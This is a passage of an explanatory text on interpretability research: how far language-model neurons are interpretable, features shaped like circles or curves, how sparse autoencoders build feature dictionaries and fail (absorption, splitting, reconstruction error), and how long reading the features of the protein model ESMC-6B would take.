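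In many recent language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so Cammarata counts each neuron as having two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model, even by the project's most generous measure.

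Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the end result might think the network had packed unrelated things together. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could call those separate uses.

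Tigges, Kowal and colleagues followed in November with more systematic tests at Goodfire, described in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word).

They first tested how many neurons matter for each token by setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted its activity into modes, each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

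Finally, they had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's activations token by token. When the researchers switched off a neuron and substituted the simulated activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. They could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

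These results are strongest where neurons are most active. A passage about Colorado is fairly easy to tell from random text, and the simulation figure applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons have most of their influence at these strong activations, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

Even a good description of a neuron doesn't show that the neuron is the right unit, because a random mixture of neurons might be just as easy to describe, as researchers reported for an image network in 2013. Tigges and colleagues included baselines with random directions for this reason. Arora and colleagues provide a separate reason to prefer neurons, since they needed far fewer neurons than numbers from the MLP output, whose axes are arbitrary.

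inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share of neurons a model needs falls as models grow, but the number rises. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token went from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also has one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With its neurons included, the model needs about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the limit, compared with the 7.8% that Goodfire kept.

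A person can understand a single neuron and still be unable to follow the computation it belongs to, because that computation is too large. Size also makes it hard to survey every neuron in a model. At one minute per neuron, reading through Qwen3-8B would take about three and a half years of full-time work.

### Judging a neuron by what it does

Two weeks after the Goodfire study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offered another reason why neurons had seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Most earlier work had described a neuron by the inputs that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to text about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatic description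 based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons were generally related to the fact.

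In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with tools that need extra training. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This suggests that scientists can start with neurons, which need no extra training, but that a trained direction will often do better if labeled examples exist.

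Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, set two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. Freiesleben found that single neurons often failed both. The newer studies test the second condition directly by switching neurons off and changing their outputs, so they answer this philosophical objection better than lists of striking examples did.

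Some recent evidence favours directions over neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a 2025 study, compared the neurons of the image network AlexNet with its principal components, the directions along which its activation vectors vary most. The principal components accounted for the network's behaviour more completely and were easier for people to interpret. AlexNet dates from 2012, so Cammarata's point about older designs may explain part of this result. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic still assumed that neurons are polysemantic.

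### Features that need more than one direction

A neuron or a direction gives a single number that can go up or down, and some properties don't fit on a line. The days of the week come round again after Sunday. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days in a circle within a plane of their activation vectors, and do the same with the months. If Monday is day 0, one can write the position of day k as

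(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Moving forward two days then means turning about 103 degrees around the circle. The small network in the first section added numbers modulo 113 in a similar way. When Engels and colleagues changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions such as "What is two days after Monday?" changed, so the model was using the circle to calculate.

Someone who inspected only the first of the two coordinates would find the value 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. That direction would look polysemantic, although the circle as a whole is orderly.

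Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a more elaborate case in 2025 when they studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to keep track of how many characters the line contains, and it represents this count as a position on a curve that winds through a handful of dimensions. To determine how much room is left, it rotates this curve against another one that represents the width of the line. A sparse autoencoder cuts the curve into dictionary features, each active over a certain range of counts. A person inspecting those features one by one would see several rough counters and could easily miss that they all track a single quantity.

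Scientific data contain many quantities like this, such as temperature, which varies continuously, and the seasons, which repeat. In the most common type of protein helix, each amino acid is about 100 degrees further around the helix than the one before, so a protein model might well represent that angle on a circle. A list of directions would then have many entries for a single angle, making the feature space look larger than it is. Treating the circle as one feature would shorten the list and show how the values are related. But a researcher first has to work out which directions belong together, and with enough directions to choose from, some will form a neat shape by chance. Changing the position on the curve and checking the effect, as Engels and colleagues did, helps rule out a chance pattern.

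### Whether a network is a list of features

Understanding a network by listing its features requires a large assumption, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis. This is the assumption that everything a network computes consists of features, that each feature has its own direction, and that a person can understand each one by itself. If so, a long enough list would describe the whole network. There is good evidence that many properties have directions, such as electric charge in the protein-folding networks that Lu and colleagues studied, but this doesn't show that everything in a network does.

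There may be no correct length for a list of a network's features. Suppose a network represents which of the twenty amino acids is present and whether it is buried or exposed. The list could have 22 entries, one for each amino acid and one for each condition. It could also have 40, one for each combination, such as "buried histidine". The longer list describes each case more exactly but hides that the network treats the two properties separately. A list long enough to give every example its own entry would explain nothing.

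A related problem arises if a network uses two overlapping descriptions at once. Its direction for histidine might be the sum of the directions for several properties, such as having a ring and being able to bind a metal ion. One can then describe the same activation vector as "histidine" or as the list of properties, but including both would count those properties twice. Some later calculations might use the histidine direction and others the metal-binding direction. A method that only has to reconstruct the activation vector needs just one of the descriptions, so it can reconstruct the vector perfectly and still omit a direction the network uses.

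Some of what a network computes may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which is not a property of the program's input. A similar item in a network would be hard to describe from examples of what activates it, though one could understand it from how the network uses it. Some knowledge may not be stored as a separate item at all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. For example, a chess player can always move the knight correctly without having the rule written down anywhere in the mind.

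A list of features also doesn't show how they are connected. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of features has to interact through the narrow residual stream, where their directions overlap. As a result, two features that are never active together can appear strongly connected in the weights. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. A survey would have to separate these accidental connections from the real ones.

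Lists of features can still be useful, though these objections count against treating a list as complete. Someone who wants to know whether ESMC-6B uses metal binding to predict the histidine needs only that one direction to be real. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to decompose models fully into components, had shifted much of its effort elsewhere. The reasons were largely practical, such as the need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models, so the decision is weak evidence about whether a full decomposition is possible.

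### Choosing a unit for a scientific model

| Unit | What it makes easier | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | The network itself supplies the list, and one can switch each neuron off without training anything else | A property spread thinly over many neurons |
| Direction | Finding a property that many neurons share, then adding or removing it | Curves, which appear as many separate entries, and the true number of features |
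| Curve or surface | Seeing order, cycles and distances between values | Anything outside the group of directions that the researcher chose |

The case for neurons is still untested on the kind of model this scientist is studying. Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, Arora and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all worked with models of images or text. ESMC-6B is a transformer, like the language models among these, so its neurons may be similar. Sparsity would be easy to check by setting weak activations to zero and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

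Legibility is harder to carry over to protein models, because it depends on the reader as well as the network. We can see that "diy" and "do it yourself" belong together because we know English. If a neuron in ESMC-6B responded to two stretches of amino acids that look nothing alike, the stretches might share an ancestor, a shape or a function, or the network might have grouped them arbitrarily. Often neither a biologist nor a language model asked to describe the neuron could tell which. Looking at the neuron's output helped in the case of "John", but in a protein model that output may be only a slightly higher probability for one amino acid. Features for which nobody has a concept, the kind Boge worries about, would look exactly like tangled neurons.

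The choice of data also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire texts, points out that researchers wanted interpretability partly to explain what models do in unexpected situations. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text may do something else in unusual text. The same concern applies to proteins, where researchers are likely to find something new in unfamiliar families. A description based on well-studied enzymes could be accurate for nearly every sequence in the database and wrong for such a family.

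For the histidine, the scientist can start with Biohub's directions, because they already have summaries, and then check which neurons write to the most promising ones. If several directions respond to neighbouring values of the same quantity, the scientist can also test whether they form a curve. The results will depend on how well the directions match features that ESMC-6B actually uses, and therefore on the method that produced them.

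## Extracting a list of features with a sparse autoencoder

Biohub found its roughly 16,000 directions with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each of ESMC-6B's activation vectors from a few entries in a long list. If the superposition hypothesis is right and each activation vector is the sum of a few features, then a list that rebuilds many vectors this way should consist largely of those features. Researchers call the list a dictionary and each entry a dictionary feature, whether or not the original network uses it. Nobody has to specify the features in advance, so the method could find some that biologists have no name for.

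### Rebuilding a vector from a few entries

To make a dictionary, researchers first run many proteins through ESMC-6B and save the activation vector of each amino acid. According to *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, Biohub's overview of its released dictionaries, the vectors can come from the residual stream or from a single MLP block, which shows only what that layer adds.

The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score for the vector and sets all but a few scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction and adds up the results. In symbols:

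encoder: z = σ(E(x − b) + c)
decoder: x′ = Dz + b
error: ‖x − x′‖²

Here x is the activation vector, x′ is the rebuilt one, and z is the list of scores. E has a row of weights for each entry, and each entry's direction is a column of D. The constants b and c are also learned, σ is the rule that sets scores to zero, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between x and x′. When x has 2,560 numbers and there are 16,384 entries, E and D contain about 84 million weights in total.

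Suppose that activation vectors have only two numbers and that the dictionary has three entries. To keep the example short, let b and c be zero and let the encoder use the same weights as the decoder. The scores for the vector (−1, 2) are:

| Entry | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 2 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |

If σ keeps only the highest score, the decoder computes 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1.6, 1.2). This misses the original by (0.6, 0.8), a squared error of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If σ keeps two scores, the decoder also adds 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and recovers the original (−1, 2) exactly, but the description is longer because it has a second active entry.

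Training reduces the error in small steps against its slope, as in the two-charge network. With one active entry, the slope of the error with respect to entry 2's direction is −2 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−2.4, −3.2). Subtracting 0.1 times this slope from the direction gives (−0.56, 0.92). The decoder then produces (−1.12, 1.84), and the error falls from 1 to 0.04. The same procedure adjusts the encoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens of text to train their largest dictionary.

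Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activation vectors. An autoencoder that reconstructed every vector perfectly would score 100%, and one that always returned the average vector would score 0%.

### Keeping most entries inactive

Without some pressure towards few active entries, the autoencoder could use thousands of them for every vector, and nobody could read the result. In early designs, σ only replaced negative scores with zero, and the training loss included a charge for activity:

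loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The sum of the scores is called the L1 norm, and λ sets the penalty per unit of activity. The penalty also lowers the scores of the entries that should be active, which makes the rebuilt vector too short. In the example above, with λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when entries 2 and 3 have scores of 1.8 and 0.8 instead of 2 and 1, and the rebuilt vector is (−0.96, 1.72). Halving every score and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) prevented this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by multiplying each score in the penalty by the length of its direction.

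Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty, leaving only the squared error in the loss, and used TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The user chooses k directly instead of searching for the λ that gives about the right number of active entries. TopK also rebuilt vectors more accurately than the L1 design with the same number of active entries. Biohub uses TopK for ESMC-6B.

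One drawback of TopK is that it gives every vector exactly k entries, however much there is to describe. An amino acid in a loose, featureless stretch gets as many as one in the middle of an active site. The BatchTopK variant keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of vectors, so some vectors get more entries than others. Another design, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each entry. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the best current designs and nearly equivalent.

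### Choosing the dictionary size and the number of active entries

A user of TopK has to choose how many entries the dictionary contains and how many may be active at once (k). For layer 60 of ESMC-6B, Biohub offers dictionaries with 8,192 to 131,072 entries and values of k from 16 to 512. It has studied the dictionary with 16,384 entries and k = 64 most closely, and this is the one with machine-written descriptions. About 0.4% of its entries are active at any one amino acid.

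Biohub uses metal binding to illustrate how a dictionary's size affects its features. A small dictionary might have a single feature that is active at all metal-binding sites. A larger one might have separate features for zinc fingers (small folds held together by a zinc ion), iron–sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. The scientist studying the histidine could therefore find "binds metal" in one dictionary and "zinc finger" in another. Both descriptions would be correct, but the first might lead the scientist to test for any metal and the second to test for zinc.

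A larger dictionary also rebuilds vectors more accurately, though with diminishing returns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. Each dictionary had between 35 and 44 active entries on average. An eightfold increase in size, from 768 entries to 6,144, cut the error by 40%. A further 16-fold increase, to 98,304 entries, cut the remaining error by only 30%.

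If the dictionary is too small, its entries may blend related features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes this to the squared error, which is lower when one entry roughly represents two related features than when it represents one exactly and ignores the other. An entry in a protein dictionary might point partly towards metal binding and partly towards some property that often occurs with it. Because the entry would be active in roughly the right places, a reader could easily miss the mixture.

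An autoencoder can be allowed too many or too few active entries. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a test on artificial data in which 11 features were active on average. An autoencoder allowed 11 active entries recovered the true features. With 5, it mixed features that tended to occur together, and every entry was affected. With 18, it also mixed features, but many entries were still right. Allowing too many therefore seems safer than allowing too few, at least in data this simple. Nobody knows the right number for ESMC-6B, and there may not be a single right number, because some amino acids probably need more active entries than others.

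Choosing whichever settings give the smallest error for the fewest active entries does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could have an entry for every possible activation vector. It would then rebuild each vector perfectly with a single active entry, but it would not show what any two vectors have in common.

### The large dictionaries of 2024

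In 2023, researchers at Anthropic extracted readable features from a one-layer language model, but it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues showed that it did, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4.

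Some of the entries were very specific. One entry for Claude was active on computer code that added numbers, even when one function did the adding by calling another. Templeton and colleagues raised its activity while the model was reading a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model then answered 3 and explained that the function returned a sum. This is good evidence that Claude used that direction to represent addition. For 82% of the entries sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the entry, so the entries were not simply copies of neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found the entries much easier to interpret than neurons, but the 2026 work on neurons has reopened that comparison.

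Many of the entries, however, were dead, meaning that they were never active over a long stretch of data, such as 10 million tokens. About 2% of the entries were dead in the smallest Claude dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which had about 12 million working entries out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead entries when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7% in their largest dictionary by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a term to the loss that trains dead entries to rebuild what the active ones miss.

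Even the largest dictionary lacked concepts that the model had clearly learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in the text. Chemical elements that people often write about nearly always had an entry, while obscure ones did not. A concept had an even chance of getting its own entry if its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working entries, so a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working entries. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of such a model might take billions or even trillions of entries.

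A list of features can capture a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, but someone searching the list for New York City would not find it.

This is a concern for anyone hoping to discover new biology in ESMC-6B. If the same rule held for proteins, a dictionary of 16,384 entries would lack separate features for most properties that occur at fewer than about one amino acid in 16,000. Undiscovered properties are likely to be rare, because common ones have had more chance of being noticed.

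Gao and colleagues also measured what the GPT-4 dictionary left out by putting the rebuilt vectors back into the model and running it from there. By one common measure, the dictionary recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when all the numbers in the vectors are set to zero. But setting them to zero wrecks the model, so almost any dictionary looks good by comparison. They preferred to measure how much computing it would take to train an equally good model. With the rebuilt vectors, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing GPT-4 had needed.

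### When a general feature splits or develops holes

The metal-binding example is a case of feature splitting, in which one entry in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower entries in a larger one. The smallest dictionary for Claude had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found separate entries for words starting with a capital L and words starting with a lowercase l, which a reader can easily combine. Splitting causes more trouble when the larger dictionary loses a general feature that the network uses. A dictionary with entries only for zinc fingers, iron–sulfur clusters and calcium loops would not show that ESMC-6B treats all three as metal binding.

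Splitting shows up when one entry detects a property poorly but several together detect it well. Chanin and colleagues tested for this by training a simple classifier on the best entry, then on the best two, and so on, and looking for a jump in accuracy.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Here the general entry survives but is inactive in some cases where it ought to be active, because a more specific entry has taken over its job. Suppose that ESMC-6B represents metal binding as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the site is also a zinc finger. Other metal sites then have the vector (1, 0) and zinc fingers have (1, 1). Two dictionaries can rebuild both exactly:

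| | Entry for metal binding | Entry for zinc fingers | Active at a zinc finger | L1 norm at a zinc finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful dictionary | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Both entries | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Absorbing dictionary | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | Zinc finger entry only | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower penalty, so training with an L1 penalty favours it. TopK favours it too, because the place it frees can go to another entry that reduces the error. The encoder can easily make the switch by subtracting the second number from the first when it scores the metal entry, which gives 1 at ordinary metal sites and 0 at zinc fingers. A biologist who looked at the metal entry would see only metal sites and would have no reason to suspect that the zinc fingers were missing.

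Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One entry seemed to detect words starting with S, but on the word "short" it was inactive and an entry for "short" was active instead. The second entry's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first entry's did. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When they switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off made little difference.

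They reproduced the effect with artificial data containing four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features. The cause is therefore very likely the pressure to keep few entries active, combined with features that form a hierarchy. Absorption appeared in all of the several hundred dictionaries they tested, and it was worse in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active entries.

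Such hierarchies are common in biology. For example, every zinc finger binds metal, and every serine protease is an enzyme. So ESMC-6B may represent metal binding at the histidine even if the metal entry is inactive there.

### The part of the vector that is never rebuilt

The three dictionaries trained on Claude each explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Gao and colleagues found signs that enlarging a dictionary would never remove all of the error. Their measurements fitted best if the error levelled off above zero, which suggests that a lack of room for features is not the only cause.

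Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict this remaining error by multiplying the original activation vector by a fixed table of weights. Across several hundred dictionaries, they could predict between 15% and 72% of the error, depending on the dictionary, which would not be possible if the error were random. They could predict the size of the error even better, accounting for 70–95% of its variation in most layers.

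In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. The predictable part shrank, which suggests that it contains most of the features that don't have an entry yet. As a check, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the unpredictable part left more unexplained, 59% against 54%, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest but consistent with the first result. If the trend continues in larger dictionaries, some of what the network represents will never appear in a dictionary of this kind.

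Both parts of the error also contain something that the model uses. When Engels and colleagues put either part back into the rebuilt vectors, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to how much they had restored. It is unclear what the unpredictable part consists of. Engels and colleagues suspect that it includes nonlinear combinations of features, while Gao and colleagues mention noise and structure in which many numbers are active at once.

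Anyone using a dictionary can measure its error at a particular point by comparing the rebuilt vector with the original. Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly struggle with the same tokens as small ones, so if the 16,384-entry dictionary rebuilds the histidine's vector poorly, a bigger one will probably rebuild it relatively poorly as well. Experimenters can also correct for the error. When Chanin and colleagues switched an entry off, they added the error back to the rebuilt vector so that nothing else about the model's computation changed.

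### Why no dictionary size gives the definitive list

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call the units of such a dictionary canonical, which they define as unique (there is only one such list), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit can be divided further).

Researchers tested for completeness by adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which meant they contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now counting it twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary for GPT-2, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary was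 especially bad at reconstructing vectors where such entries were active, which supports the view that it was missing information and not just describing it more coarsely.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are less often atomic. In the earlier example of buried or exposed amino acids, describing a buried histidine takes two entries from the list of 22 but only one from the list of 40 combinations. Training the autoencoder to use few active entries therefore favours the longer list, even though the network has no additional features.

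To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 entries from its own list of 2,304. It split an entry for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test the pieces more generally, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's pieces and had it choose the entry from five candidates. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

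Leask and colleagues conclude that no size makes a dictionary unique, complete and atomic, and that users should choose whatever size suits their task. Their evidence is strong for the dictionaries they studied, though these came from only two language models and were far smaller than the Claude dictionaries. The evidence is weaker for the networks themselves. The pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they usually didn't fully reconstruct an entry like Einstein. And even if a direction can be divided, later layers might still use it as a whole. Testing this would require changing the pieces separately and observing how the network responds.

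This means that "binds metal" and "zinc finger" can both describe the histidine, because there is no single correct list of features. The consequence for a survey is more serious. Someone who understood all 16,384 entries would understand only one way of dividing up what ESMC-6B represents, and a dictionary of another size would divide it differently.

### What nested dictionaries repair

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that general features would survive in a large dictionary. Their autoencoder, which they named after Russian nesting dolls, has to rebuild each vector several times. It first uses only the entries at the start of the list, then a longer portion, and finally the whole list. The loss adds up the errors:

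loss = Σₘ ‖x − x′ₘ‖²

where x′ₘ is the vector rebuilt from the first m entries alone. In the metal example, suppose that the metal entry comes first and that the smallest portion contains nothing else. An absorbing dictionary leaves that entry inactive at a zinc finger, so the smallest portion rebuilds nothing and has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. If the entry is active, the error is 1. Absorption now has a cost, and the general entry stays active while later entries add the details.

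Bussmann and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using a dictionary of 65,536 entries in five nested portions. The results below compare it with an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary. Both had 40 active entries on average. The absorption rate is the share of cases in which a specific entry activated in place of the general entry for a word's first letter.

| | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
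| Entries needed to recognise a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionary took about 50% longer to train and had a small loss in reconstruction, but it removed most of the absorption. That seems worthwhile for someone who wants to read the entries. The absorption test used only first letters, but the nested dictionaries were also better at isolating other concepts, such as separating a person's profession from their gender.

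Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a stricter test on artificial vectors made from 16,384 known features, which let them compare the dictionary entries with the true directions. Nested dictionaries came closest to the true features despite their poor explained variance. Another design, which picks its active entries one after another, rebuilt the vectors better but did not find the true features. Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether a dictionary has the right entries. None of the designs recovered the features perfectly, even though the data met the method's central assumption that every feature is a direction, and real networks are unlikely to be easier.

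Nested training is now widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, were trained this way. But the user still has to choose the portion sizes, and the dictionary still fails to rebuild some of the vector. The smallest portion is also a small dictionary, so it may blend related features as *Feature Hedging* describes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that redundant entries and unstable meanings remain a problem, and a second training run may produce a different list.

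Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in TopK dictionaries, so the scientist should expect some in Biohub's. For metal binding, the scientist can check by training a classifier on ESMC-6B's original activation vectors, using the many known metal-binding sites listed in databases. Sites that the classifier recognises but the metal entry misses are possible cases of absorption, and the entries active there show where the information may have gone. This check requires a list of known examples, which nobody has for a property that has not been named.

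## Counting the features and trying to display them

To find a property that nobody has named, a scientist would have to read through a dictionary without knowing what to look for. We can estimate how long that would take for ESMC-6B.

The layer 60 dictionary with machine-written descriptions has 16,384 entries. One minute is enough to read an entry's summary and glance at a few example proteins, but not to test anything. At that pace, one determined person could get through the whole dictionary in 273 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work.

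But ESMC-6B has 80 layers, and Biohub concentrated on layer 60 because representations about three-quarters of the way through the model often work best across different tasks. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides about Biohub's preprint, Yoo links the middle layers with an enzyme's class and the later ones with contacts between distant residues. Someone studying an enzyme therefore has good reason to examine other layers as well as layer 60.

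Biohub has trained a 16,384-entry dictionary on the residual stream at each layer and a 131,072-entry dictionary on the output of each MLP block. For layer 60 it also offers 30 alternatives, one for each combination of five sizes and six limits on the number of active entries. The table assumes one minute per item and 2,000 working hours a year.

| What a person would read | Items | Time |
|---|---|---|
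| One dictionary for layer 60 | 16,384 | 7 weeks |
| One dictionary for each of the 80 layers | 1.3 million | 11 years |
| All 30 alternatives for layer 60 | 1.5 million | 13 years |
| The MLP dictionaries for all 80 layers | 10.5 million | 87 years |

Biohub chose these sizes before training, so the totals are the number of dictionary entries, not the number of features that ESMC-6B uses. The model could have fewer features than entries, because the same feature can be entered many times. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a property computed at layer 30 may still be there at layer 60, with a separate entry in every dictionary in between. The model could also have more features than entries, because dictionaries tend to miss rare properties.

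### From single entries to combinations

A survey must also show how the features fit together, so reading every entry would not be enough. Any two entries might interact, as "binds metal" and "histidine" plausibly do. The 16,384 entries form 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 pairs, or about 134 million. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take about 1,100 working years.

Pairs are only the simplest case, since 64 entries are active at each amino acid. The number of ways to choose 64 entries from 16,384 is

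16,384! / (64! × 16,320!) ≈ 10¹⁸⁰

Without the limit of 64, any number of entries could be on at once, and there would be 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10⁴⁹³². The limit therefore rules out nearly all of them. Nearly all of the rest never appear in the training data, because each amino acid produces only one combination. Yoo reports that Biohub trained the dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, which here are essentially amino acids, so the training data contained at most 8 billion combinations. Reading that many at one per minute would take about 67,000 working years.

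Sparsity reduces the number of pairs much less. With 64 active entries, each amino acid has 2,016 active pairs, so each possible pair appears about 120,000 times on average across 8 billion amino acids. If the entries were independent, practically every pair would appear. Regularity in the proteins themselves rules pairs out. For example, an entry for segments that cross a cell membrane should rarely be active at the same amino acid as an entry for loose, disordered stretches.

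The same regularity makes it possible to group entries. EvolutionaryScale's *Explore the model's map of biology*, by the company that developed the ESM models before Biohub acquired it, sorts features into 10,000 "topics", using the full protein sets of 81 organisms. A topic is a combination of features that tend to appear in the same proteins, such as those involved in translating genes into protein. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates each protein's list of features v as a sum of topics t:

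v ≈ w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …

None of the numbers may be negative, so topics can only add to one another. But 10,000 topics are only 39% fewer than 16,384 entries, and they still form 50 million pairs. Features that share a topic may never be active at the same amino acid, so a reader would still have to find out whether they interact.

Grouping entries by theme saves more time but loses detail. According to Latent Space's *ESM*, notes to a podcast with Biohub's head of science, about 686 entries, or about 4% of the dictionary, concern disordered regions, the parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. Filing them all under "disordered" would hide the fact that some of them distinguish regions that resemble prions from regions rich in polar amino acids. A biologist looking for something new would want those distinctions.

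Regularities make the space of combinations small enough for a network to learn, but a person would have to know what they are before using them as a shortcut. Researchers have therefore tried to show many features at once, or to show each one in a form people can grasp quickly.

### Flat maps of the features

Google's PAIR research group made a map of 16,384 features from a language model because sifting through thousands of them is hard. Yoo's slides include a similar plot for ESMC-6B. Each feature is a dot, and features that resemble each other should lie close together.

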